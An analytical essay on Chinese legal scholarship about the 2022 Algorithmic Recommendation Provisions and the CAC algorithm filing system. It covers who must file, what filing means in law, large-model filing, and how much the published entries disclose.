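# Chinese Legal Scholarship on the 2022 Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions and the Algorithm Filing System

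## What the 2022 Provisions require and how an algorithm is filed

China's algorithm filing system is an official record of the algorithms that online services use to select, rank or generate what people see. Since 1 March 2022, the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services ("the Provisions") have required many companies that run such services to file information about their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The Chinese term for this filing is *beian* (备案), which means putting something on record. The CAC issues a number for each filing and publishes part of the material. Chinese legal scholars disagree about who must file, what an accepted filing means in law and how much the public learns from it.

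### Origins and legal rank

The CAC released a draft of the Provisions on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to the *Translation* (2021) of the draft by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy. Nine party and government bodies, including the CAC and the Central Propaganda Department, then issued a broader policy document dated 17 September, the Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the Guiding Opinions gives their goal as a "comprehensive algorithm security governance structure", which officials were to build over three years. Filing was one of the plan's supervision tools, along with risk monitoring, security assessments, ethics inquiries and action against violations. Under Point 9, officials were to establish filing, publish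 its status and "clarify the scope of algorithm filing". The Provisions established the filing system but did little to clarify its scope.

The official text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), is dated 31 December 2021 and names the heads of the CAC, the police ministry, the ministry in charge of industry and telecommunications, and the national market regulator. The draft had put the CAC alone in charge. Graham Webster notes, in a summary of the changes published with DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), that the final version added the other three bodies as supervisors while the CAC kept overall coordination.

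The Provisions are a departmental rule, a binding rule made by central government departments that ranks below laws and the State Council's administrative regulations. Article 1 bases them on three laws (on cybersecurity, data security and personal information) and an administrative regulation on internet services. Under Article 2, any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise prevails, and the penalties in Article 31 apply only where such laws and regulations set none. The Provisions' lower rank limits what the four issuing bodies could create on their own authority, which bears on whether an accepted filing amounts to permission.

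### Five types of algorithm

Article 2 covers five types of algorithm that provide information to users, and it uses "recommendation" broadly enough to include software that writes text and software that sends couriers to addresses. The Provisions name the types without defining them. The table condenses working definitions that Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, two lawyers at the firm Guantao, give in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a filing guide for companies. Three of the table's examples come from notices that the video site Youku and UC Browser give their users.

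| Type | What the algorithm does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Generative or synthetic | Generates or edits text, images, speech or video, or helps a person to do so | A chatbot that drafts a letter |
| Personalised push | Uses data on a person's attributes or behaviour to distribute content | Youku suggesting programmes on the basis of age, region and viewing history |
| Ranking and selection | Sets or adjusts the order in which content appears | The hot list in UC Browser |
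| Search and filtering | Matches content to a query, or screens it against set conditions | The search box on Youku |
| Dispatch and decision-making | Matches supply with demand, or plans routes | A delivery app assigning an order to a courier |

The list ends with the character 等 ("and other such"), so the wording allows a sixth type. Liu Tianlong's study of the filing duty and its difficulties, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), nevertheless treats the five types as a closed set.

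### Who has to file

Every service that uses one of these algorithms must obey the Provisions, but Article 24 requires only providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to file. These are roughly services through which people can voice opinions to the public, or through which someone could move the public to act. The Provisions do not extend the filing duty to whoever designed the algorithm. Liu defends that choice by arguing that a technique does no harm to users until somebody turns it into a service.

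The Provisions define neither half of the threshold. Lawyers and scholars have filled the gap from the 2018 rules on security assessments for internet services, which use almost the same phrase. Article 2 of those rules, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), has two items. The first covers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, streaming, information sharing, mini-apps and services with similar functions. The second covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can incite people to specific activities.

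Strictly speaking, the 2018 list defines the phrase only for the 2018 rules, but there is a decent textual argument for borrowing it. Article 27 of the Provisions requires providers that meet the threshold to carry out a security assessment under the relevant state regulations, and it would be odd if the same words covered different companies in Articles 24 and 27. The list doesn't settle hard cases, however. It clearly covers a microblog, but for a shopping app with product reviews, or a map, its second item mostly repeats the words that needed defining.

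Practitioners have responded to the doubt by reading the threshold broadly. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, advise that a service may qualify if its direct or indirect audience is fairly open and not limited to specified users, or if it merely lets users comment, leave messages or post. Wang and Yang go further and advise companies to assume that providing any information to the public may be enough. On either reading, few consumer apps could safely assume they fall below the threshold. The CAC's practice also suggests a broad reading, since Xie and Zhao found that the filings it had published by August 2023 included dispatch algorithms, which have only a weak link to public opinion.

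*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on a Guangzhou city government site, omits Article 24's threshold when it describes ordinary filing. It states that every company or institution using recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services must file. A marginal comment left in the file quotes the article's narrower wording beside that sentence.

A company unsure whether it must file also has commercial reasons to do so. Wang and Yang report that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers require a completed filing before they list deep synthesis or generative AI apps, and that in July 2024 a district of Guangzhou offered up to 200,000 yuan to companies that completed a filing.

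Liu objects that an unexplained threshold invites disputes between providers and regulators, and proposes four factors for deciding who files: the algorithm's level of risk, its connection with the public interest, how far its content can be explained, and the company's standard of compliance. The first two have some merit. Article 23 already tells regulators to grade providers by content category, number of users, importance of the data, degree of interference with users' behaviour and influence on public opinion, but only influence on public opinion decides who must file. An algorithm that governs couriers' working days could score high on the other measures and low on that one, and so might not have to be filed. The remaining two factors are harder to accept. Liu would require prior licensing, a much heavier burden than filing, for algorithms that are hard to explain, and would let regulators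 accept directly whatever a company's own assessment could explain. This would place the most trust in the company, which has the most to gain from a favourable assessment.

### What a provider submits, and when

A provider files online, in two stages. It first enters information about itself, and only once that has passed review can it enter the algorithm and the products that use it. The Guangzhou guide lists four main documents:

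- a letter of commitment;
- a statement of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security;
- the self-assessment report, the provider's own account of the algorithm's security risks, which goes to the regulator and stays unpublished;
- the public summary, a short text that the provider drafts for publication.

Xie and Zhao single out the security statement and the self-assessment report as the substantive documents, since they must describe the company's internal organisation, rules and safeguards. In practice, a company needs some of these arrangements in place before it can complete the filing. Liu notes that it needs a dedicated body for algorithm security and a procedure for emergencies. Article 24 lists the provider's name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, the self-assessment report, the proposed public text "and other such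 information", which lets the CAC ask for more through its forms. Neither the article nor the guide's list of documents mentions source code.

Article 24 gives a provider ten working days from the day it starts the service to file, so an algorithm can lawfully be in use before it is on file. The secondary literature can mislead on this point. Liu argues that filing should work as a check before launch and cites Articles 24 and 25 in support, but the official wording of Article 24 sets the deadline after launch. Liu also paraphrases Article 25 as requiring the authority to have the provider complete a deficient file, but under the article itself the authority refuses the filing and gives its reasons.

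The security assessment under Article 27 is separate from the self-assessment report. The 2018 rules require a provider to submit the security assessment report to the local internet regulator and the police before it brings a new service of this kind online. Xie and Zhao explain that the police run the platform for submitting it. The provider of a new short-video app would therefore submit this report before launch and file its algorithm shortly after.

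Article 25 gives the national or provincial internet regulator thirty working days from receiving the materials to respond. It must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the filing if the materials are complete, or refuse and explain why if they are not. Completeness is the only test in the article, which sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

According to Xie and Zhao, the process usually took two to three months in 2023 because the regulator often asked companies to correct or supplement their files. Article 25 does not include this correction step. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article on filing for generative AI, calls for rules to govern it. These would confirm the authority's duty to receive materials and review them procedurally, list clearly what it must tell a filer to correct, and set different review standards for different classes of algorithm. Until such rules exist,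 the Provisions contain little that a company can hold the regulator to when its file is repeatedly returned.

Once a filing is accepted, Article 26 requires the provider to display the filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. Each algorithm has its own number, so one service may display several. Youku, for example, displays 网信算备110108381509704220013号 for its search algorithm and a different number for its personalised recommendations.

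After filing, a provider must report any change in the filed information within ten working days. If it ends the service, it must cancel the filing within twenty working days and make "appropriate arrangements." If it fails to cancel, the regulator cancels the filing under Article 33.

### Deep synthesis, generative AI and large-model filing

Two later sets of rules extended this procedure to new groups. In November 2022 the CAC and two ministries issued rules on deep synthesis, the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Familiar examples are face-swapping and voice conversion. According to Xie and Zhao, Article 19 of those rules requires providers that meet the threshold to file under the 2022 Provisions, and it applies the same procedure to companies that supply them with technical support. A firm that sells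 a voice-cloning model to app makers can now have a filing duty even if it never deals with the public.

The interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a generative AI service that meets the threshold to undergo a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing under the Provisions. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude purely internal use. Xie and Zhao warn that they may also cover a trial version with enough testers, an app that merely wraps another company's model, or a product sold only to businesses if those businesses make it available to the public.

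Officials operate a special procedure for large models, which companies call large-model filing, although Article 17 does not describe one. On the text of the Provisions, ordinary filing is a check that the documents are complete, while large-model filing also includes tests of the product. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company obtains a form from the provincial internet regulator, assesses itself and submits a much longer file: the security assessment report, details of the training data, the rules for labelling it, the list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also provide test accounts with and without the additional content-moderation layer, so that examiners can see what the model produces without it. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model, then passes a successful application to the national CAC, which repeats both steps. A company that fails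 at the national stage has to start again.

Services that call an already filed model through a programming interface can use a lighter route called registration (登记). The company does not submit a security assessment report, and the local internet regulator handles the registration. Registration is now more common than filing. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC counted 224 new registrations and 133 new large-model filings over two months. Apps already online must display the name of the model they use with its filing or registration number.

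### The single system of November 2026

By 2026 a company might have had to use separate CAC systems for its algorithms and for any blockchain service. On 9 November 2026 the CAC shut down both and launched a single system for filings on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, blockchain and other new technologies, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026) that anyone can search the new site by company name, filing name or filing number.

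The two-paragraph notice concerns only where companies file and where the public looks filings up. The 2022 threshold, documents and time limits still apply, and Article 24 still directs providers to the old algorithm filing system by name. Local offices also keep a role alongside the single website. Eleven days after the launch, the CAC was still directing providers of generative AI services to their local internet regulator for filing or registration.

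## Is a filing a notice or a licence?

Under Article 25 of the Provisions, the regulator checks that a filing is complete and issues a number. Chinese legal writers disagree about whether that number is permission to operate, an official endorsement, or little more than a receipt. The answer affects whether a service without a number is breaking the law, whether its provider can take the regulator to court, and whether a number protects a provider whose algorithm later causes harm.

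In the 2025 article on the filing duty, Liu Tianlong distinguishes four positions on what filing is: a licence, an official confirmation, a notification, or a "factual act" (行政事实行为). An authority performs a factual act, such as archiving documents, without aiming to change anyone's legal rights or duties.

### The four positions

The argument that filing is a licence rests on its effect. The provider submits details of itself, its algorithm and its products, the authority decides whether to accept the filing, and an algorithm without one stays out of the market. On this view, the procedure is a licence in substance, whatever the rule calls it. Article 33 of the Provisions gives the argument some support. It has the regulator revoke a filing obtained with false materials, and revocation makes more sense for something the authority has granted than for a notice it has only acknowledged.

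Supporters of the confirmation position accept that filing does not change the provider's own rights and duties. They argue that it changes how others may treat the provider, because the state acknowledges in its own name that the company has met the requirements, and users can rely on that. The best textual evidence is Article 26, which requires providers to show users the filing number and a link to the published record. But Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of administrative filing in general, notes that an authority confirming a fact has to verify that the materials are true, because the confirmation's credibility depends on it. Checking only for missing documents does not verify that the materials are true.

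On the notification view, filing gives the government information for later policy and enforcement. The authority must accept any file that meets the requirements, and acceptance shows only that the provider has met its duty to file. The provider still bears the algorithm's risks. This position is the closest of the four to the wording of Article 25.

The factual-act position also holds that the regulator collects and archives documents so that it can supervise the provider later, and that any legal consequences come from a later act, such as a penalty. This would explain how the Provisions can require a filing that does not itself grant or remove anything.

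Notification and factual act barely differ in their legal consequences. Liu rejects notification because it leaves out supervision, since filing also helps regulators trace how a company designed and tested an algorithm and lets the public keep watch. Liu describes the purpose of filing fairly, but a notice can serve supervision just as well.

The dispute is also less developed than the four positions suggest, because most of the works Liu cites are about other subjects. For the licence position, Liu cites a 1991 survey of Chinese administrative law and a 2017 article by Zhang Bo on licence-type filing, whose title refers to its "drawbacks". For confirmation, Liu cites a 2009 article by Chen Wenqu and Zheng Ning about homeowners' committees, and for the factual act, a 2012 book and a 2015 article on administrative filing in general. Only the two works cited for notification, by Sun Qingbai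 (2020) and by Yue Ping and Miao Yue (2021), are about algorithms, and both came out before the Provisions took effect. It was Liu who applied the other three positions to algorithms.

Liu makes less use of two articles devoted to algorithm filing, both titled *论算法备案制度*, and attributes none of the four positions to them. Liu cites Zhang Jiyu (2023) for the premise that algorithm filing is a kind of administrative filing. Liu cites Xu Ke and Liu Chang (2022) only on the question of who files, for the point that developers often build algorithms for providers under contract and that the developer and provider are sometimes the same company.

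### Problems with the factual act

Liu argues that filing is a factual act, meaning an official act that does not directly produce legal effects, because the regulator reviews only the form of the documents, not their substance.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because how closely an authority reviews a filing doesn't determine the legal effect of its decision. A regulator can check only that the documents are complete and still decide, by accepting or refusing the filing, whether a company has met a legal duty. Acceptance also triggers the company's duty to display its filing number. Liu could reply that this duty comes from the Provisions and not from the regulator's decision, but many decisions that plainly have legal effect also trigger duties set by law.

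Liu's proposals weaken this position. Liu opposes licence-type filing, arguing that it would create a barrier to entry and hold back technology. Yet in the same article, Liu calls for strict examination and "hard approval" (硬性批准) in advance, and for an "algorithm licence" before anyone uses generative AI for purposes such as art editing and film-making. Liu does not explain why film-making needs more control than a news feed.

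For Liu, filing can work well only if it is classified as a factual act. This is hard to reconcile with the more sympathetic reading, that filing is a factual act now and should become something stronger. The classification would no longer be true once the authority could keep an algorithm off the market by withholding approval.

### Wang Youhai's types of filing

Wang Youhai rejects the view that administrative filing in general is a factual act. Wang argues that it is a legal act for which Chinese law has not yet settled a standard form. In Wang's account, filing has legal force because legislation imposes the duties on both sides, and it has legal effect because it creates a duty to file and a continuing duty to comply with the filing requirements. The argument for legal effect is weaker than the argument for legal force, since the duty to file exists before the authority does anything.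 Duties that begin when the authority accepts the filing, such as displaying the filing number, would have supported it better.

Wang's test for telling a filing from a licence is more useful. A licensing system prohibits an activity for everyone except those the authority approves, while a filing system prohibits nothing and only imposes a duty to report. A 2020 document from Hefei's market regulator created a licensing system under the name of filing, because it barred firms that had not filed from maintaining lifts in the city.

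Wang finds four types of filing in Chinese practice and accepts only the first three in the table as true filings. Wang considers the fourth a disguised licence and wants officials either to abolish it or to convert it lawfully into a formal licence. In the meta-regulatory type, companies regulate themselves and the authority examines the result afterwards.

| Type | When the party files | What the authority reviews | Example |
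|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Before the activity | Form | Class I in vitro diagnostic reagents, before production |
| Notification | After it begins | Form | Patent licence contracts |
| Meta-regulatory (后设型) | After it begins | Substance | Senior managers of financial holding companies, within five days of the decision |
| Licence-type | Before the activity | Substance | Food producers that want to export |

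Wang does not discuss algorithms, but the scheme fits them well. As the Provisions are worded, ordinary algorithm filing belongs to the notification type, because Article 24 sets a deadline after launch and Article 25 limits the review to completeness. In practice it may lean towards the meta-regulatory type, because the provider has to assess its own algorithm and the regulator's frequent requests for corrections suggest that officials read the contents. Large-model filing matches the licence type because it involves tests before launch.

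Officials can examine an ordinary algorithm only to a limited extent. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, who studied the filing system's user manual for the Carnegie Endowment (2022), concluded that the regulator does not appear to receive the code and that self-assessments could be "anything from cursory to comprehensive". The CAC's templates for different kinds of algorithm should make an empty report harder to submit, but officials are still mainly reviewing what the company has written about itself.

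### Evidence that filing works as prior approval

In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare the Chinese system with Britain's register of government algorithms and describe the Chinese one as "pre-market approval". They write that deploying an algorithm without a filing number is illegal. For ordinary algorithms, this is hard to reconcile with Article 24, which allows ten working days after launch to file. Their separate comparison of China's two procedures is more careful and finds substantive review only for large models. They acknowledge that they studied the system's design and could not easily observe how officials verify submissions.

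App stores provide the best evidence that ordinary filing can control access to the market. Pi and colleagues report that some stores have removed non-compliant apps under regulatory directives and now ask for a filing number before listing new ones. Their paper does not name the directives, but the request for a number is consistent with Wang and Yang's account of phone makers' stores. An app that can't get into the main stores loses most of its access to users, even if the Provisions allow it to operate.

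According to Xie and Zhao, a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023 the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that they lacked the licences required in China, but it named only a licence from the industry ministry and did not mention algorithm filing with the CAC. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that filing works as a licence. It does show that a store will remove apps in bulk when it believes their legal documents are missing, and that it may not distinguish carefully between those documents.

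Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, and they read this as industrial policy. The subsidy gives companies a reason to obtain a filing number, but it does not make operating without one unlawful. If anything, it favours the confirmation position, because the local government is treating the number as proof that a company has achieved something.

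The evidence of prior approval is much stronger for large models, which officials test before they issue a filing number. The Guangzhou guide calls this procedure a "launch filing" (上线备案). Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing it involves.

*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a 2025 article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, recommends a "notice and commitment" system for generative AI filing. An applicant would promise to meet the stated conditions, and the authority would rely on that promise and check later. The system would be linked to companies' credit records and combined with random inspections and closer supervision of companies with poor records. Chinese reformers have used notice and commitment to lighten licensing, and Wang Youhai regards replacing approval with filing as a further step towards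 deregulation. The proposal therefore suggests that filing for generative AI has already moved some way from a simple notice, since it would make filing lighter by adopting a technique from licensing reform.

### Whether a departmental rule can create a licence

Under the Administrative Licensing Law, only laws, administrative regulations and decisions of the State Council may create national licences. A departmental rule may only set out details for a licence that one of these has already created. Liu writes that the Provisions established algorithm filing in legislation for the first time, so the four issuing bodies had no existing algorithm licence to add details to.

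If supporters of the licence position are right about how filing works, the requirement exceeds the power of the bodies that issued it and does not give the CAC a lawful power to license algorithms. A lawyer who wants to uphold the Provisions therefore has good reason to read Article 25 as providing only for a completeness check.

That reading can justify ordinary filing but not large-model filing as officials run it. The interim measures on generative AI are also departmental rules, and their Article 17 does not mention the tests that officials require a model to pass before launch. Calling the process a preventive filing would not solve the problem, because a 2016 State Council opinion on fair competition, quoted by Wang Youhai, forbids approval or prior filing procedures that have no basis in laws or regulations. Defenders of large-model filing would have to find that basis in the general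 security duties of the higher laws, which are weak support for a requirement that can keep a product off the market.

Writers on administrative law disagree about whether a departmental rule may create even a simple notice requirement. Wang reports that Wang Kewen and colleagues think it may, because filing does not directly affect substantive rights, while Liu Ping thinks it may not, because filing imposes a new duty. Wang Youhai agrees with Liu Ping and would require a law or regulation for all three types of filing. Applied to algorithms, that requirement would put the whole filing duty in doubt.

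This standard is demanding compared with existing practice. According to Wang's figures, only about 22 per cent of the filing requirements that State Council bodies administer come from laws and administrative regulations, while about three fifths come from ministry rules. The standard is better understood as a proposal for reform than as a description of how Chinese government works.

A statute could settle whether a filing is a notice or a licence. Article 53 of a draft AI law that Chinese scholars published in March 2024 would require providers of "key" AI to file within seven working days of learning of that designation. The authority would then have thirty working days to accept the filing or ask for more material. As Liu quotes it, the draft would give filing a firmer legal status but keep it as a form of notice, since it states no power to reject an algorithm on its merits.

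### One refusal, one acceptance

Suppose two companies launch short-video apps on the same day, and each files its recommendation algorithm eight working days later. The regulator refuses the first company a filing number because it finds the self-assessment report unconvincing, but accepts the second company's filing. A year later, the second company's algorithm recommends videos of a dangerous stunt to children, and a child is injured copying it. The four positions lead to different conclusions about these cases.

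| Position | May the first company stay online? | Can it sue over the refusal? | Does acceptance shield the second company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | No | Yes | Only against a charge of operating without permission |
| Confirmation | Yes, but without official recognition | Yes, because the regulator has denied it a status | Users may rely on what the state confirmed, but that does not make the company's conduct lawful |
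| Notification | Yes, though it risks a penalty if its file was incomplete | Arguably, because the regulator must accept a complete file | No |
| Factual act | Yes, with the same risk | No, it must wait and challenge a later penalty | No |

The text of the Provisions suggests that the first company can stay online. It allows a service to start before its provider files, and no article requires a provider to stop if its filing is refused. Bird & Bird's *Data as a key digital asset*, a law firm's summary in English, lists suspension of business as a sanction for serious breaches, which would make little sense if every unfiled service were already banned. The company must still complete its filing, so it should correct whatever was missing. App stores may be its larger worry, because they can decline to list its app whatever the refusal's legal effect.

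The factual-act position has the worst consequences for the right to sue. The regulator rejected the first company's report as unconvincing, although the only test under Article 25 is whether the materials are complete. If filing has no legal effect, the company cannot contest that mistake until the regulator punishes it.

Wang Youhai argues that filing decisions should be open to administrative review and lawsuits, since most filing rules prescribe procedures and time limits. Chinese courts already hear such cases. The Supreme People's Court's list of causes of action includes licensing and confirmation but not filing, yet Wang finds that judges often treat filing as a separate cause. Article 25 of the Provisions requires the regulator to state its reasons within thirty working days, which would give a court something definite to review.

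The filing number does little to help the second company. The regulator reviewed documents and did not certify that the algorithm was safe for children, so the company cannot defeat the injury claim by showing that its filing was accepted. Under the licence position, it could at least argue that it had permission to operate, but that permission would not cover every way of running the service. The filing could also count against the company. Wang Youhai would hold a party liable when its actual activity does not match what it filed, so a company that had said its algorithm screened out dangerous videos would be liable if it did not.

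## What the filing system makes public, and whether that is transparency

A company can be held accountable for departing from its filing only if somebody compares the filing with what the company does. The regulator can make that comparison, but users, journalists and researchers have only the part of the filing that the CAC publishes, which is far less than the provider submits.

### One entry from the first list

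Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the CAC's first list to 12 August 2022. The list covered thirty algorithms, seventeen of them for personalised push. The first entry in a copy of the list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), is the algorithm that chooses news alerts for users of NetEase's news app.

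The table lists every published field of that entry beside related information that the filing system collects from providers but does not publish. The right-hand column combines three accounts. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) draws on screenshots in the user manual. Pi and colleagues read the filing guidance, and An Jincheng, a lecturer at China University of Political Science and Law, registered an account and looked at the forms.

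| Published field | NetEase's entry | Related information the public does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 1 | None |
| Algorithm name | NetEase Media information push algorithm | The model and the "algorithm strategy" |
| Type | Personalised push | The self-assessment report, written on a template for that type |
| Company | Beijing NetEase Media Co., Ltd. | Business licence; identity documents of the legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm |
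| Product | NetEase News (app) | Monthly active users; how users reach the function; controls over personalisation; protection for minors |
| Main use | Sends alerts to the notification bar, using past clicks and matching tags to recommend news the user may be interested in | Names and sources of training datasets; whether inputs include biometric or other personal information; risks and how the company prevents them |
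| Filing number | 网信算备110101135224302220011号 | None |
| Remarks | Blank | None |

A reader learns that the algorithm exists, which company is responsible for it and roughly what data it uses, but not how much a click counts or whether an editor can overrule the result. The entry's description of the main use would fit almost any news app. Sixteen of the seventeen personalised push entries contain the same phrase, 可能感兴趣 ("may be interested in"), whether the product is news, jobs or shopping.

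A few entries are more informative. Tencent states that it orders the stories in its top-news section through an "intervention strategy" (干预策略). Readers can tell from this that something other than popularity affects the order, but not who intervenes or on what grounds. The food-delivery company Meituan states that its dispatch algorithm estimates delivery times and matches orders with couriers. It does not explain how it estimates those times, which is what a courier would most want to know.

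Besides the list, Sheehan and Du found a public filing for each algorithm on the system's website, usually a single page with six short answers. In its filing for its "hot search" list, the social network Weibo explained that it adds a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du comment that an outsider could more or less have guessed this. Without the coefficient and the underlying data, nobody outside Weibo could recalculate the list or show that a topic was missing from it.

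The regulator may not know much more about some of these algorithms than the public does. In *算法透明层次论* (2023), An reports that the fields for the model, the training datasets and their sources were marked optional (选填), and that leaving them empty did not affect the filing. Sheehan and Du describe the dataset fields as required, but they were working from the manual, while An consulted the live form in the same month, December 2022. An's account is therefore better evidence for that period. The CAC may have tightened the form since, but information missing from a public entry is not necessarily in its files.

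### Looking up a filing

Pi and colleagues write that the Chinese system has no public web interface for searching, filtering or systematically exploring filings. They say the CAC periodically releases batches of approved filings as Word documents, which researchers have to download and combine themselves.

That claim was probably too strong even for the old system, since Sheehan and Du had reached the one-page filings through its website in 2022. It is more defensible if Pi and colleagues mean that nobody could sort or analyse the whole collection online, because they had to build their own dataset.

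The claim no longer holds for the single system of November 2026, which the CAC built partly so that the public could look up filings online. According to IT Home, users can search it by name or filing number, which mainly helps people who already know what they are looking for. A NetEase user can type in the company's name, but a researcher who wants every algorithm that assigns work to couriers needs a search by function. Britain's register of government algorithms offers one. According to Pi and colleagues, its users can also search by region, technical capability and stage of deployment, sign up for email alerts and send feedback. But it held only about eighty records in 2025, few enough that a reader could almost go through them all without searching.

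### What the lists show in bulk

Entries that contain little information can still be useful in large numbers. Pi and colleagues compared the laws, official explanations and submission templates for the Chinese and British registers under five headings: aims, legal basis, scope, information required, and disclosure and maintenance. They then counted the published entries by date, type and company, but did not try to measure whether either register works.

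A count as of November 2025 found 5,822 separate Chinese entries from 3,787 entities, 76 per cent of which had only one entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. The lists can also reveal a company's plans early. DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before it released the model that made it famous.

Pi and colleagues infer from the 76 per cent figure that most participants are small, but it does not show this, because a large company may need only one filing and corporate groups file through subsidiaries. Six Alibaba group companies appear in the first list under their own names, including Taobao, Tmall and Youku. The number of entries is also not a reliable count of algorithms in use, because ByteDance used a single entry for recommendations on Douyin, Toutiao and Xigua Video.

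In the study, generative AI services account for 67.3 per cent of entries, and technical support for generative AI accounts for another 20.0 per cent. The services share comes to about 3,900 entries. Yet by the end of October 2026, almost a year later, the CAC had counted only 1,245 large-model filings and 955 registrations, or 2,200 in total.

The most likely explanation is that the study's "generative AI" category includes deep synthesis filings, and that these make up much of the total. None of the study's seven categories is specifically for deep synthesis, and the study separates service providers from technical support, as the deep synthesis rules do. On this reading, a face-swapping app would be in the same category as a chatbot. The figures are good evidence that filings for synthetic content now far outnumber those for recommendation feeds, but they do not show how many large language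 models have been filed. Most of these entries probably never went through the tests that large-model filing involves.

### How much the public should see

Some scholars do not see thin public entries as a defect, because they consider the regulator the proper audience. Xu Feng took this position before the Provisions existed, in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* (2019), an article mainly about automated investment advice. Xu would require public disclosure only as an exception. Companies would file their algorithms' logic and main parameters with the regulator, and the public would not see them. In Xu's view, filing could replace publication, though legislators could also choose to have it supplement publication.

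Xu argues that source code changes constantly and means nothing to most customers. In finance, publishing a successful strategy could also lead competitors to copy it, so that they all buy and sell at the same time. That danger hardly applies to news alerts, although publishers would certainly write headlines to suit the formula if they knew it.

Xu starts from secrecy but makes wide exceptions. People could demand disclosure of an algorithm with a monopoly position, or of a publicly funded one that provides a general public service. WeChat and Taobao, both in the first list, might well fall under the monopoly exception. Where the law requires disclosure, Xu wants a short description of the algorithm's assumptions and limits, logic, type, functions, designer, risks and major changes. NetEase's entry covers the type, the function and a little of the logic. Xu would therefore want a fuller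 description than the CAC publishes, at least for the most powerful services.

Filing can replace publication only if officials understand what they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. The CAC has had several years to learn since then, but the public cannot check how much it has learned.

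An Jincheng rejects the idea that transparency is only a means to an end. An is responding to Shen Weiwei, who argued in 2019 that other tools could serve the same purposes as transparency, and to Chen Jinghui, who argued in 2020 that transparency was technically unachievable.

An disagrees with Shen. An concedes that openness is replaceable as a tool for proving wrongdoing or improving a model, but argues that the process of being open also has value of its own. A borrower who knows how a bank's algorithm judges applicants can adapt to it, choose rationally and trust it for good reasons. Openness also restrains the people who control algorithms, because they know others are watching. An's example is Meituan, which disclosed and improved its delivery-time algorithm after press reports that it was putting too much pressure on couriers, although a legal claim against the company would have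 been hard to win.

The Meituan case supports An's point about public pressure, but it is poor evidence for filing. Journalists created that pressure, and the company's later entry in the CAC's list would have given them almost no useful information. An wants filing to serve transparency as a value in itself, yet most of the filed material goes only to the regulator, so borrowers and couriers can't adapt to it.

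An's reply to Chen draws on research into explainable AI. People can follow some models directly, such as a simple decision tree. For others, researchers can approximate the reasoning afterwards, for instance by changing one input and checking whether the result changes. An adds that readable models are far more widely used than black boxes. This no longer describes well what companies file, since generative services run on large neural networks, and outsiders can at best approximate their reasoning. But technical limits do not explain why NetEase's entry omits the app's controls over personalisation.

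An then sorts transparency rules by how strictly they should bind:

- Soft rules would cover transparent design and open-source code. A company could decline to follow them if it explained why.
- Neutral rules would fix the procedure but leave the company some choice over the substance. An puts filing here, along with impact assessments and audits.
- Strict rules would cover the duty to tell people that an algorithm is in use, with serious penalties for silence.

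This is a sensible response to official inconsistency about transparency. As An notes, the draft Provisions would have made transparency compulsory, while Article 12 of the final text only "encourages" it. An also treats the filing system's optional fields as a sign that filing already works as a neutral rule, but they look weaker than that. An's model for a neutral rule is a shareholder's right to inspect company accounts, where a company that refuses must give its reasons within fifteen days. A provider that left the training-data field blank did not have to give a reason, so on this point the filing system demanded less than An's soft rules would.

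In *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究* (2024), Cui Dong and Xia Yupei call for "limited, appropriate" transparency that varies with who discloses, where the algorithm is used and who receives the information. Public authorities should disclose the most, large companies less and small companies only if they choose to. High-risk settings such as courts and healthcare may justify requiring a more transparent model even if it predicts less well. Ordinary users should learn an algorithm's purpose, risks, basic logic, main parameters and rough weights, while regulators should be able to see formulas and exact weights.

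By that standard, NetEase's entry is inadequate because it discloses no risks or weights. Cui and Xia would also have officials check the substance of filings against technical standards, and would exempt low-risk algorithms from filing. The first proposal depends on the second, because a regulator could not examine thousands of filings closely without dropping the low-risk ones. Cui and Xia also warn that companies can hide important facts in a mass of irrelevant disclosure, and would make companies liable for doing so deliberately.

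Some sceptics would test an algorithm from outside instead of relying on disclosure, for example by checking whether it treats similar people alike. Cui and Xia reply that a fair procedure has to account for how a decision was reached as well as for its result. This is a reasonable objection to relying on tests alone, but the public would learn much more from a good test of NetEase's alerts than from the present entry, and nothing prevents a regulator from publishing both the test results and the entry.

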